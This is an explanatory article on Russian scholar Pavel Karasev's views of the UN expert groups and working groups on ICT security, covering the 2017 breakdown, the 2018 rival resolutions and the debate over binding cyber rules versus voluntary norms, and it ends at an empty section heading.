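# Pavel Karasev on the UN Negotiations on International Information Security

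## Who is Pavel Karasev, and what are the UN talks he analyses?

Pavel Karasev is a Russian political scientist who writes about the military and diplomatic side of information and communications technologies (ICTs). He works in Moscow at the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Some of his writing covers a long series of United Nations talks on how states should behave when they use ICTs, especially against one another. From 2004 to 2025 the talks took place in two kinds of temporary body, a small Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that any member state could join. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, replaced them in 2026.

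Karasev uses the Russian term for the field, "international information security", and usually writes "the ICT environment" where others write "cyberspace". His main complaint about the talks is that they have produced rules that no state is legally required to follow.

### Karasev's posts and writings

In 2013 Karasev was a postgraduate at Moscow State University's Faculty of World Politics. His conference abstract *Cyber Defence of Russia and the USA* (2013) compared Russian and American concepts. By 2020 he was a senior researcher at IMEMO, and in 2022 he also listed an affiliation with the Center for Information Security Issues at Moscow State University's Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics. His slides for a May talk, *International Mechanisms for Countering Deepfakes* (2026), still list the IMEMO post but not the university one, which may have lapsed.

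He is also an expert of the National Association for International Information Security (NAIIS), a Russian non-governmental body founded in 2018. According to NAIIS's *Statement by the Representative of National Association for International Information Security* (2022), its main goal is to assist Russia's federal legislative and executive authorities, along with other organisations and citizens. Karasev translated the foreign speakers' papers for the proceedings of NAIIS's XVII International Forum (2023) and spoke for the association at a UN meeting in February 2025. On 3 June 2026 he took part as its expert in a panel on global rivalry. NAIIS (2026) reported that he stressed that the ICT environment links all the regional arenas of competition.

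An association with that purpose is unlikely to send a speaker to the UN to contradict Russian policy. Karasev's statements there are therefore weaker evidence of his own judgement than the work he has signed as a researcher. Not every NAIIS statement can be attributed to him, because the association did not name the representative who spoke for it at a UN meeting in July 2026.

Four texts carry his views on the UN talks.

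- **"Militarisation of Cyberspace" (2018)** is a thirteen-page chapter, in Russian, in a volume on arms control that Alexey Arbatov and Natalia Bubnova edited. Karasev has since cited it on the disagreements that kept the GGE of 2016–2017 from reporting. He has also cited it for the argument that nobody can yet guarantee that a cyber weapon will comply with international humanitarian law, the law that limits how armed conflict is fought.
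- ***Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020)** is mainly about nuclear weapons. Karasev asks how artificial intelligence and cyberattacks on command systems could upset strategic stability, a relation between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first. The UN groups on ICTs take up a few paragraphs near the end, next to separate UN talks on autonomous weapons.
- ***Evolution of National Approaches to Cyber Warfare* (2022)**, also in Russian, compares the military doctrines of the United States, its main NATO allies and Russia, and then the factors that raise or lower the risk of escalation. Karasev counts the weakness of the UN norms among the factors that raise it, and comes back to the UN groups in his conclusion.
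- **The statement of 13 February 2025** went to Burhan Gafoor, the Singaporean ambassador who chaired the OEWG, at an informal meeting with about 30 non-governmental organisations. NAIIS (2025) published a summary in four points and no transcript. The first point is that states can apply the UN recommendations only through legally binding agreements.

Karasev's body of work on the UN groups is small. Apart from the 2018 chapter, his remarks on them would fill perhaps four printed pages, and they are not the main subject of either of the two articles. His other publications are on related subjects. IMEMO's catalogue lists a 2021 article on American foreign policy in cyberspace under Joe Biden, and he wrote the chapter on military uses of artificial intelligence in a 2020 volume by Oznobishchev, Karasev and others. No article of his on the UN groups published after 2022 has been found. The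 deepfake slides cover UN documents on artificial intelligence, and there too Karasev pays attention to legal force. He marks UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as non-binding, and he puts "undertake" in quotation marks when describing what states undertake in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact.

### From the Russian letter of 1998 to the Global Mechanism

Russia brought the subject to the UN in a letter to the Secretary-General from its permanent representative, dated 23 September 1998. Writing in 2022, Karasev describes the letter as a warning about "information wars". He also quotes the Russian diplomat Andrey Krutskikh, who said Russia was the first state to raise such threats internationally. Krutskikh was an interested party, but the date is consistent with *Existing and potential threats* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, which places the first draft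 General Assembly resolution on the subject in 1998. In the resolution that followed, 53/70, the Assembly expressed concern that ICTs could be used for purposes at odds with international stability and security. Chronologies date the resolution to 1998 or 1999 because the Assembly's session ran across both years.

In 2001 the Assembly asked for a first group of experts. The table below shows the full sequence since then.

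| Years | Body | Consensus report |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | First GGE | None |
| 2009–2010 | Second GGE | 2010 |
| 2012–2013 | Third GGE | 2013 |
| 2014–2015 | Fourth GGE | 2015 |
| 2016–2017 | Fifth GGE | None |
| 2018–2021 | Sixth GGE | 2021 |
| 2018–2021 | First OEWG | 2021 |
| 2021–2025 | Second OEWG | Progress reports in 2022, 2023 and 2024; final report in 2025 |
| From 2026 | Global Mechanism | Permanent forum; first substantive plenary 20–24 July 2026 |

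Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) point out in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* that four of the six GGEs and both OEWGs agreed on substantive reports. Diplomats call the accumulated result the "framework of responsible state behaviour". It has five parts: a shared understanding of threats, a set of norms, the affirmation that international law applies to ICTs, measures to build confidence between states, and help for countries with less capacity.

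### How the groups work, and why one state can block a report

The most obvious difference between a GGE and an OEWG is membership. Fifteen states took part in the third GGE, according to Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025). Karasev lists the twenty members of the fourth, which included the five permanent members of the Security Council and countries such as Ghana, Estonia, Malaysia and Colombia. An OEWG is open to all 193 UN members, so there is more discussion. Dominioni and Persi Paoli counted 3,210 statements by states over the eleven sessions of the second OEWG.

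General Assembly resolutions set the mandates for both kinds of group, and some mandates have been more ambitious than others. In its 2001 resolution, the Assembly was concerned with existing and potential threats and "possible cooperative measures" against them. It gave the second OEWG a more active task. Kastelic (2026) recounts in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* that this group was to develop the norms further "as a priority" and, if necessary, change them or add new rules. The group also had five years for the work, while the first five GGEs had about two years each, going by Karasev's dates. One should not make too much of the contrast in mandates, because the fourth GGE wrote the norms in the first place.

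Both kinds of group adopt their reports by consensus, so a text passes only if no participating state objects to it. Every state, large or small, therefore has a veto, which it can use on a single paragraph or the whole document. If one state out of twenty objects to a sentence, the other nineteen can't outvote it as they could under majority voting. They must drop the sentence, find wording that state will accept, or finish without a report.

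The number of vetoes depends on the type of group. The fourth GGE had twenty, and the other 170-odd UN members had no say at that stage. In an OEWG, every UN member has a veto. Both OEWGs produced reports and two GGEs did not, although one would expect more vetoes to make agreement harder. Eight groups are too few to prove anything, but size alone clearly does not decide the outcome. Negotiators can also save a report by leaving out whatever divides them. Dominioni and Persi Paoli acknowledge that, for this reason, the second OEWG's reports could not fully reflect all views.

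A finished report goes to the General Assembly. In 2015 the Assembly welcomed the fourth GGE's report without a vote and called on all member states to be guided by it. A text negotiated by twenty governments thus became the reference for every member state. However, Kastelic records that Cuba and Iran raised concerns about the norms' legitimacy in the second OEWG, although no state openly opposed the norms. The Assembly can also act by majority vote, so a veto inside one group does not prevent it from creating another, and in 2018 it created two at once.

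### Voluntary norms and binding rules

The fourth GGE's report contains eleven norms of responsible state behaviour. Karasev singles out two on critical infrastructure, meaning systems the public depends on, such as power grids. The first is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that breaches its international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. The second is that a state should take appropriate measures to protect its own critical infrastructure.

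The word "should" marks the norms as voluntary. A treaty binds the states that have consented to it, usually by signing and ratifying. If one of them breaks it, that state commits a wrongful act under international law, and the injured state can demand that the conduct stop, claim reparation and, within limits, take countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal. A state that disregards a voluntary norm risks criticism and some loss of reputation, but the norm itself gives nobody a legal claim. The Assembly's call to be guided by the norms does not make them binding, because its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Karasev called such rules "soft law" in 2020 and again in 2022.

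International law still binds states when they use ICTs. The third GGE agreed in 2013 that it applies, in particular the UN Charter, which is a binding treaty. A cyberattack that amounts to a use of force is therefore illegal whatever the status of the eleven norms. The infrastructure norm quoted above refers to a state's existing obligations, so part of what it covers is already binding. Since 2015 the groups have discussed law and norms under separate agenda items, but Kastelic finds that delegations still conflate the two.

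According to NAIIS's summary of the 2025 statement, Karasev allowed for binding agreements that are bilateral, multilateral or regional, as well as universal ones.

### Information security and cybersecurity

The two main camps also use different terms for the subject of a treaty, as Karasev explains in his 2022 article. The United States and other Western countries speak of cybersecurity, which concerns technical threats to networks, data and the equipment they control. Russia, China and several others speak of information security, and he notes that Russian strategic documents avoid the prefix "cyber" altogether. Information security covers the technical threats and also what he calls "information-humanitarian" ones, which work through deliberate harmful influence on the minds of individuals and of society. A cybersecurity agreement could therefore be limited to code and machines, while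 an information security agreement could also cover broadcasts and social media posts.

The dispute is visible in the titles of UN groups. The sixth GGE had "cyberspace" in its name, while the OEWG that ran at the same time kept the older wording, "information and telecommunications". Dominioni and Persi Paoli use "ICT" and "cyber" interchangeably and say in a footnote that they intend no value judgement. Agreed definitions would help, but Karasev finds none in the GGE reports. He thinks more highly of two glossaries produced jointly by an institute at Moscow State University and the American EastWest Institute.

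He also argues that the two concepts had been converging in the years before 2022. As evidence, he cites official definitions that cover more than damage to machines. Britain's 2022 cyber strategy describes offensive operations as having a "physical, virtual or cognitive effect", and the French defence ministry counts disinformation among cyberattacks. In American military usage, "information operations" include influencing an opponent's decisions.

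Karasev's evidence is weaker than his claim. Germany's definition, one of those he quotes, covers only attacks on information systems. The American case is hardly a recent shift, because he traces information operations to a 1996 Pentagon directive. He compares none of these definitions with an earlier one from the same country, so the list shows overlap but not change over time. The definitions also mostly describe what armed forces do or face, and a government may plan to influence what people abroad think without accepting that a treaty should treat content as a threat.

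Karasev says that the convergence did not improve cooperation. He attributes this to differences in states' approaches, not in how they understood the threats. His explanation depends on the convergence being real. If Western governments still did not regard harmful content as a matter for international security rules, the parties also disagreed about the threats.

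## How does Karasev explain the 2017 breakdown and the two parallel groups?

In 2020 Karasev credited the GGEs with two significant achievements. They recognised that international law applies in the ICT environment, and the fourth group wrote the 2015 report with its norms of responsible behaviour. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR had picked out the same two steps at a conference described in Mueller (2017), *ICTs in the Context of International Peace and Security*. She called the affirmation of international law the greatest achievement of the 2013 report, and said the 2015 report then added norms.

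Besides the two on critical infrastructure, the report's eleven norms include one against harming other states' computer emergency response teams. PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia’s National Interests* also lists this norm. Russia accepted that all eleven are voluntary. Its 2018 draft resolution, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018), describes the norms as "voluntary and non-binding".

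The 2015 report settled less about law than Karasev's praise suggests. Western experts had wanted it to mention the right of self-defence, and others had refused. According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), they compromised by recalling that the UN Charter applies in its entirety, which implicitly includes its article on self-defence. They also avoided the words "international humanitarian law" and merely noted four of its principles: humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. Vignard thought that readers can often learn more from what a GGE report leaves out than from what it contains, and gave this passage as an example.

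### The failure of 2017

In 2020, Karasev explained the failure in a couple of sentences. He wrote that the 2015 experts had not reached a final understanding of how to apply the norms, so the next GGE had to look for one, and "existing contradictions between the states" then prevented it from producing a report. He refers the reader to his 2018 chapter for those contradictions. No copy of the chapter has turned up, so his view of them has to come from his other texts.

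The group's chair, the German diplomat Karsten Geier, gave more detail in October 2017, at the meeting recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017). The Assembly had asked the 25 experts to study threats, norms, confidence-building, capacity-building and how international law applies to states' use of ICTs. Geier reported "significant convergence" on nearly all of this, including agreement on many practical points such as how to notify another state of a serious incident. The experts remained deeply divided on some aspects of international law and on recommendations for future work. Geier kept seeking agreement for weeks after the last session in June and proposed an extra informal meeting. The overwhelming majority of experts accepted his terms, but not all did.

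Karasev's summary is therefore accurate but incomplete. It leaves out the dispute over future work and the group's growth from 15 members to 25 since the first GGE. Vignard said that some of the newcomers did not regard the earlier reports as cumulative and wanted to reopen points in them.

Accounts of who blocked the report also differ. Just Security blamed a small number of states, including Cuba and "reportedly" Russia and China, for rejecting the legal passages, while Geier named nobody. The American expert, Michele Markoff, was also dissatisfied with the final draft. In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group*, Markoff (2017) told the other experts on the last day that the draft fell short of the mandate because it did not deal adequately with international law. Karasev's neutral word "contradictions" suits this disagreement, in which some experts found the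 text too strong and at least one found it too weak.

He had offered a more practical diagnosis in October 2017, at the conference that Mueller recorded. Karasev was then at Moscow State University's Institute of Information Security Issues. Judging by its title in *ICTs in the Context of International Peace and Security*, an entry in the Russian academic database ИСТИНА, his talk, written with Anatoly Streltsov, was about how international law on ICTs should develop. Karasev said that the GGEs had agreed on some basic issues, including the duty to abide by the basic principles of international law, but had still not reached consensus on how to make the legal framework more effective. He added that the more topics a group has to discuss, the harder it may be to negotiate them. He therefore said that legal questions such as sovereignty or the UN Charter should go to a separate group of legal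 specialists, possibly within the International Law Commission, the UN's body of jurists.

Geier's account lends this some support. The experts lost a good deal of agreed guidance on contact points and incident response because they could not agree about law, and a separate group on practical measures might have saved it. But Markoff did not want the practical measures on their own. She thought a report without a clear position on the law would send a "troubling and potentially destabilizing signal". A government with this view has little reason to give up the leverage of a single package.

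### Preventing cyber conflict or regulating it

In 2022 Karasev blamed poor cooperation on differing approaches, not on differing views of the threats. Geier's briefing is good independent evidence for his claim about the threats. Geier said the experts shared concerns about malicious use of ICTs by states, non-state actors and proxies, the spread of malicious tools, and terrorist and criminal use. He also mentioned concern about states using ICTs to interfere in one another's internal affairs, but did not say how many experts shared it. Any disagreement about harmful content would probably have appeared on this last point.

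Karasev describes the Russian approach in the words of Andrey Krutskikh, Russia's expert in the 2016–2017 group. In 2015 Krutskikh said that Russia and its partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS wanted to prevent the use of ICTs for military and political purposes, not to "legalise or regulate" conflicts in the information space. According to Karasev, Russia had pursued this goal from the start, and its aims extended to an agreement banning such use.

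Three bodies of law were in dispute in 2017, and all of them concern what a state may do once prevention has failed.

The right of self-defence allows a state to use force against an armed attack. Cuba objected to what it saw as an attempt in the draft to equate malicious use of ICTs with such an attack, which could then justify a military response. Just Security answered that very few cyber operations would be serious enough to count as armed attacks, and that the right exists whatever weapon the attacker uses.

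Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal but are permitted against a state that has broken the law, to make it comply. The standard example is hacking back. Cuba saw this as an invitation to unilateral action and preferred multilateral settlement of disputes. Some opponents pointed out how hard it is to establish who carried out an attack. Just Security answered that the law already puts this risk on the responding state, which acts illegally if it picks the wrong culprit, even after a reasonable inquiry.

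The third point of dispute was international humanitarian law. The Cuban representative said that affirming it for ICTs would "legitimize a scenario of war and military actions". Krutskikh took a similar position. *Back to Square One*, an analysis from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, reports his view that the use of force is absolutely inadmissible in both cyberspace and real space. He blamed political polarisation for the group's failure. Markoff had heard the argument often during the sessions and called it a "false dichotomy". She thought a report could both encourage peaceful settlement and set out a victim's lawful options, and that omitting those options would mean not telling states that the law limits their responses.

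Markoff and Just Security make the stronger legal argument. Humanitarian law applies to every armed conflict, including an illegal one, and applying it does not imply approval of war. The political worry had some basis, though. Karasev lists official statements that treat a cyberattack as possible grounds for a military response, including the 2011 American strategy and the 2018 French review. A UN report that mentioned self-defence would have given such policies some endorsement.

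Russia's own documents make its objection harder to defend. Karasev quotes the Russian armed forces' "Conceptual Views" of 2011, which claim a right of individual or collective self-defence, by any means international law allows, if a conflict in the information space escalates into a crisis. This is close to what Western experts wanted the GGE to affirm in 2017, but Karasev does not compare the two. He also reports that the Russian defence minister announced the creation of information operations troops in 2017. He regards such forces as an unavoidable response to what other states were building. That may be so, but other governments can justify their cyber commands in the same way.

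Markoff overstated her case too. She concluded that the states unwilling to affirm these rules believed they were free to act in cyberspace without limits. Russia was at fault for being selective about the law, not for rejecting it. Its draft resolution of the following year confirmed that international law, and the Charter in particular, applies to ICTs. The draft repeated the 2015 report's list of Charter principles, which includes non-intervention and the ban on the use of force but not self-defence.

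In October 2017 Karasev, like his government, said that experts should seek to prevent the military use of ICTs. He also has a technical reason for doubting that humanitarian law is enough. In 2022 he criticised the belief, held in some military circles, that cyber weapons make it easier to spare civilians. He pointed out that Stuxnet, the malicious program used against Iran's nuclear facilities in 2010, had spread far beyond its target, and that nothing in the ICT environment marks a system as civilian or military.

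This is a sound reason for caution, but it does not support leaving humanitarian law out of a UN report. That law forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between military and civilian targets. If Karasev is right about cyber weapons, affirming the law would rule out many of them and so help with prevention. He also may not see prevention and regulation as alternatives. The English abstract of the same article refers to a framework for the "regulation and prevention of cyber conflicts", and he laments in his conclusion how difficult both have become. His view on this point is closer to Markoff's than to the one in Krutskikh's slogan.

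### The two resolutions of 2018

A year after the failure, Russia and the United States each proposed a new group. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, voted on both proposals on 8 November 2018.

| | Russian draft | American draft |
|---|---|---|
| Group proposed for 2019 | Open-Ended Working Group | New Group of Governmental Experts |
| Sponsors | 34, including China, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan | 51, including all EU members, Japan and Ukraine |
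| Committee vote (for–against–abstaining) | 109–45–16 | 139–11–18 |
| Final resolution | 73/27 | 73/266 |

The full Assembly adopted the Russian text on 5 December by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record.

The two sponsors sharply criticized each other's drafts. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 27 Texts, Including 2 Proposing New Groups*, the American delegate complained that the Russian draft imposed a list of unacceptable norms. The Russian delegate said the American draft was a product of narrow Western interests and would waste resources. Several other speakers said the Russian text excerpted the GGE reports in a way that distorted their meaning.

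That complaint had some merit. The draft welcomed a single list of "rules, norms and principles". Some entries were voluntary norms, worded as what a state "should" do. Others, such as the statement that states "must not use proxies" for wrongful acts, came from the GGEs' conclusions about existing law. The preamble also affirmed a right and duty to combat "false or distorted news", a concern that belongs to the Russian concept of information security.

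Writing in 2020, before either group had finished, Karasev said that the international community "was divided" in 2017 and that "two competing associations" had followed. He thought it remained to be seen how effective they would be. The votes show a narrower division than his wording suggests. In committee, all 45 states that voted against the Russian draft voted for the American one, and all 11 that voted against the American draft voted for the Russian one. These 56 states, which include Russia, China, the United States and nearly all of NATO, were plainly divided. But 81 states voted for both drafts, and five states (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea, Malawi, Samoa and Sierra Leone) sponsored both. Indonesia's delegate said that the two groups could complement each other, and Singapore's saw no incompatibility.

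By 2022 Karasev had dropped the word "competing" and described a GGE in which the United States played the leading role and an OEWG under the informal leadership of Russia and China. He noted that talks had continued despite the split, and added in a footnote that the United States had taken part in the OEWG and Russia had joined the GGE. This description is better than the one from 2020, although "leading" fits mainly in the sense that these states proposed and promoted the groups. Russia could still block the GGE's report, and the United States could block the OEWG's.

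### The reports of 2021 and the Biden–Putin summit

The GGE and the OEWG both agreed on final reports in 2021, and Karasev links their success to the meeting between Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin that June. The presidents gave cybersecurity special attention and announced a joint consultative group, whose tasks included agreeing which critical infrastructure should be off limits to attack. Karasev believes that these decisions gave a "positive impulse" to cooperation, both between the two countries and internationally. As evidence, he cites the positive end to both groups' work and a resolution that Russia and the United States prepared together, which the General Assembly adopted late in 2021.

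The dates rule out the first piece of evidence, because both groups had finished their work before the presidents' summit on 16 June. The UN Secretary-General's note (2021) transmitting the OEWG's report is dated 18 March. The GGE held its final session on 28 May, and UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, gives the same date for the High Representative's remarks on the adoption of that group's report. Preparations for the summit might conceivably have improved the mood in the GGE's last weeks, but Karasev credits the decisions taken at the summit itself.

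In his second piece of evidence, the events are at least in the right order, with the presidents' agreement coming before the joint text. The agreement could well have made it easier for their diplomats to draft a text together, but so could the two consensus reports, which gave both governments something to welcome without reopening the quarrel of 2018. The order of events is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Progress at the UN may also have contributed to the presidents' agreement by making cybersecurity a more promising subject for them.

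The reports had not removed the underlying disputes. Basu, Poetranto and Lau (2021), in *The UN Struggles to Make Progress on Securing Cyberspace*, wrote in May, between the two adoptions, that the root causes of instability remained. Karasev also wrote that the joint resolution brought the two countries' positions together only "to some extent". Its title combined the titles of the rival 2018 resolutions almost word for word, but replaced the American "cyberspace" with "the use of information and communications technologies". The text also mentioned possible future binding obligations, which Karasev saw as the part to build on.

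## Why does he hold that voluntary norms are not enough, and what do critics answer?

Karasev's main worry about the UN norms is escalation. He sees nothing in them that would stop a conflict from growing if a government misread a cyberattack and retaliated against the wrong country. He makes this argument in parts, across his articles of 2020 and 2022.

1. The norms do not bind.
2. States have no agreed way to apply them. In 2022, seven years after the fourth GGE wrote the norms, Karasev still found no clear mechanism for doing so.
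3. Key terms have no legal definition. His example is state borders: no legal text settles where one state's zone of responsibility in the ICT environment ends and another's begins. He quotes Anatoly Streltsov, who argues that without agreed borders sovereignty can't help states fulfil their obligations in good faith.
4. Attribution is slow and uncertain. An attack can come from any place with a network connection, and existing tools cannot identify its source quickly and accurately. Buyers can find the components of cyber weapons on the black market. Karasev therefore expects that terrorists or other third parties could attack under a false flag, making the attack look like someone else's work.
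5. Governments fill the gap with public attribution. In his view they "appoint" a culprit, often for political reasons, without a proper inquiry or proof of guilt. Karasev adds that some other states then accept the accusation without evidence, and that no international legal mechanism exists to investigate it.
6. A mistaken accusation could escalate. The American cyber strategy of 2018 kept military force among the possible responses and, as he reads it, named Russia and China among the main opponents. Both have nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear posture also allows for launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land, so its leaders might have very little time to find out what had happened.

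In 2022 Karasev named the intent of several states, rather than the lack of binding rules, as the greatest danger. He argued that these states have the doctrine, equipment and will to use ICTs more actively for military and political purposes, whatever the risks. All his examples are American. A treaty would reduce this danger only if those states joined it and complied with it.

### Why no cyberattack had caused a major escalation

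In the same article Karasev acknowledged that no cyberattack had yet led to significant escalation, especially in the military sphere, even though there had been many attacks. He cited Russian deputy prime minister Yuri Borisov, who said that hackers had attacked Russia's critical information infrastructure more often in the first half of 2021 than in all of 2020.

He gave two reasons. The first is that attacks are hard to attribute, presumably because a government that does not know who attacked it has cause to hold back. He added that this uncertainty also raises the risk of a mistaken response, especially if states automate their counterattacks. The second is deterrence. The main powers have indicated which attacks they would answer, and in June 2021 NATO recognised that a series of significant attacks might together amount to an armed attack.

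These reasons are awkward for his case because neither involves binding rules. Deterrence of this kind rests on what governments announce on their own. It also depends on attribution, since a threat of retaliation only worries attackers who expect to be identified. A critic could fairly say that voluntary norms and deterrence had been enough up to 2022. Karasev answers that in a period of high tension, any serious incident that one side takes as crossing a red line could set off increasingly destructive countermeasures. That is reasonable up to a point. Some quiet years are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, but they also do not show that a treaty would prevent one.

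### The claim of 2025

Karasev's position had hardened by February 2025, when he spoke to the OEWG's chair as an expert of NAIIS. According to the association's summary, he now held that states could not apply the UN recommendations at all without binding agreements, from bilateral to universal.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Under one of the two norms on critical infrastructure, a state should protect its own systems, which a government can start doing now by passing a law or spending money. The claim is more plausible for norms of restraint, where each government wants some assurance that its rivals will also hold back.

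Karasev's position is close to the official Russian one but not identical. In March 2023 the Russian delegate, Irina Tyazhlova, told the OEWG that states' accountability could be discussed only after they had adopted a universal binding agreement (*Statement by Representative of the Russian Federation Ms. Irina Tyazhlova*). Karasev's list also allows for an agreement between two governments.

### An illustration: a blackout under a false flag

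In a hypothetical case, states A and B are in a military standoff in midwinter when a malicious program cuts the power to A's capital. A's investigators trace the commands to servers in B, but a third state, C, has hijacked those servers because it wants A and B to fight.

C's attack clearly violates the norm against attacking critical infrastructure. B neither carried out the attack nor knowingly supported it, so B has not violated the norm. But the norm includes no procedure for establishing that. A accuses B in public, B denies it, and no body has the authority to examine the servers. If C were a criminal gang, the norm would not apply to it at all.

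The norm on protection is even less useful. Under it, A should take "appropriate measures" to defend its grid, and A may well have done so. A blackout doesn't prove that A failed to, and the norm contains no standard by which an outsider could judge.

The rest of the 2015 report helps a little by asking states to consider all relevant information after an incident and not to knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. A careful government in A would hesitate to announce its suspicions, but a frightened one could do so without breaking any binding rule on evidence.

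A treaty could oblige B to preserve the server records and hand them over within, say, 48 hours. It could also require A and B to consult before A responded, and provide a panel of investigators. If B refused to cooperate, everyone could see that it had breached the treaty, even if nobody could prove who had sent the commands. This is the best argument for binding rules in such a case, since it is much easier to establish whether a government has handed over records than whether it launched an attack.

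Other problems would remain. C could have forged the records, or stayed out of the treaty. A might have evidence from spying that it would not show to a panel. Above all, an inquiry takes weeks, and leaders might have only minutes to respond in the case that worries Karasev most, an apparent attack on nuclear command systems.

### The Russian concept for a convention

In March 2023, Russia submitted its own treaty proposal to the OEWG, the nine-page *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations*, which sets out what a convention could contain. It is a government document, later than both of Karasev's articles, and should not be attributed to him.

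The concept lists eleven threats and then 21 principles for preventing and resolving conflicts. The principles include both infrastructure norms. Under one, attacks on infrastructure are inadmissible, while the other refers only to the "importance" of appropriate measures to protect it. Other principles rule out unsubstantiated accusations, especially as a reason for sanctions, and forbid blaming a state solely because an attack came from its territory. In the invented case, this last rule would protect B. States would also have to set up mechanisms to prevent attacks from their territory and cooperate in tracing the source.

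Much of the concept fits Karasev's argument, in particular its binding form and its limits on public attribution. It fits less well on definitions, because it uses terms such as "computer attack" and "national information space" without defining them and does not explain how states would draw borders in the ICT environment. It calls for verification under UN auspices but leaves the details to later negotiations.

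It also covers much that is not part of his argument about escalation, including threats such as monopolies in the technology market and information that harms a country's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment".

### The reply that existing law already binds states

Many governments deny that there is a legal gap. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, a study of the second OEWG's debates, describe a large group of states that consider existing treaties, custom and general principles sufficient. These states regard the law as technology-neutral, so it covers a cyberattack as it covers any other act. They say that a common understanding of how it applies is still missing. Customary law also has rules on when an act is attributable to a state and what that state then owes the victim.

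This reply seriously weakens Karasev's argument. He is right that the norms are not binding, but it does not follow that states are free to attack power grids. If C is a state, its attack on A's capital is very probably already illegal.

Russia and its partners answer that the special features of ICTs prevent existing law from applying automatically. Kozyulin (2026), of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, writes in *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations* that Russia, China and several partners believe many key rules of humanitarian law currently have no practical application to cyber incidents and need clarification. Tyazhlova was blunter, saying that opponents of a treaty want "to keep their hands free in information space".

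Karasev's point about undefined terms is better than either of these answers, and disagreements among Western allies support it. According to Kozyulin, France holds that another state violates French sovereignty, at the least, when its cyber operation compromises French information systems. Britain doubts that sovereignty alone prohibits anything beyond what the rule against intervention covers. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that France also treats the duty to stop others from misusing one's territory as a legal obligation, while Britain prefers to discuss it under the voluntary norms. So it is unclear whether B had a legal duty to secure its servers.

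States could settle such questions by agreeing on interpretations, without a new treaty. Several governments, including those of Brazil, the Philippines and Egypt, see no contradiction between the two approaches and think work on existing law could lead to new rules later. They seem to be right, so the two sides probably disagree less than they appear to in their speeches.

### The reply that a treaty would meet the same obstacles

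A binding rule does not make an attacker easier to identify, and inspectors cannot count cyber weapons as they count missiles. Karasev's own account supports the critics here, because he describes these weapons as specialised software that people can buy in parts. He also recounts that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control scheme, added "intrusion software" to their control lists in 2013 and in 2017 exempted technology shared for reporting vulnerabilities or responding to incidents. Karasev complains that the exemptions open a semi-legal route for proliferation. They also show how hard it is to restrict attackers' tools without hindering the people who repair the damage, and a treaty would face the same difficulty.

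The two sides disagree about the evidence required for attribution. Russia holds that no government should publicly blame another without presenting technical proof. According to Kozyulin, the United States sees no legal obligation to disclose the evidence and considers itself entitled to decide on its own. Australia, Denmark and France also told the OEWG that no such obligation exists, although Gronke and Steinbrecher note that some states thought accusations should be substantiated.

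Karasev overstates his complaint about public attribution. Neither article gives a case in which a government named the wrong country, and evidence that a government keeps secret may still be good evidence. Weber (2023), in *The Dangers of a New Russian Proposal for a UN Convention*, published by the American Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the United States has been especially open about its evidence and that Russia's own attributions lack proof. He regards attribution and sanctions as matters for each country to decide and as a way to hold attackers to account. Karasev still has a point about procedure, because a third country usually cannot check the accusation and has to decide whom to trust.

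Russia responds to the verification objection by saying that the treaty would include a monitoring mechanism. Kozyulin also points to the UN convention against cybercrime, which Russia proposed and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It provides for sharing electronic evidence of serious crimes, and he thinks this could help make attribution more transparent. The comparison is limited, because a government that will often help to catch a criminal has strong reason to withhold records when it is the suspect.

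Lumiste, a legal scholar at the University of Tartu, doubts in *There and Back Again* (2023) that Russia would accept any outside scrutiny. She notes that the Soviet Union resisted outside supervision when states negotiated the Geneva Conventions, and that Russia withdrew its signature from the International Criminal Court's treaty in 2016, just after the court's prosecutor had found an international armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine. She is predicting from past conduct, but the concept gives little reason to reject her prediction because it leaves the powers of the verifying body open.

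Weber has a further practical objection: negotiations would take years and use up the diplomats whom smaller countries need for other work.

### The reply that the concept serves state control

Weber says the concept's list of threats comes "from an authoritarian playbook", because it puts social and economic stability first. He is particularly suspicious of a passage that treats the lack of mechanisms for "de-anonymization" as a threat. He thinks Russia wants to legitimise extensive surveillance at home.

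This objection is a problem for Karasev's argument, which treats anonymity as a main cause of slow attribution. Governments could reduce anonymity by making users identify themselves, but that would expose dissidents and do little to identify a state that works through hijacked computers.

Weber also found no mention of international human rights law in the March text. The updated text cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in support of free expression, but it allows restrictions "in accordance with the legislation" to protect, among other things, national security, public order and morals. The Covenant allows restrictions for the same purposes but also requires them to be necessary. The updated text omits this requirement, so Weber's concern still applies.

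Humanitarian law is missing altogether, as it was from Russia's position in the 2017 dispute. In a December 2022 statement quoted by Lumiste, Russia argued that states have not agreed on whether malicious use of ICTs can be an armed attack, so there is no basis for judging it under humanitarian law. Lumiste replies that this confuses the right to use force in self-defence with the rules for fighting a conflict, and that the conflict may well have begun with tanks and missiles.

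### The reply that Russia breaks the rules it proposes

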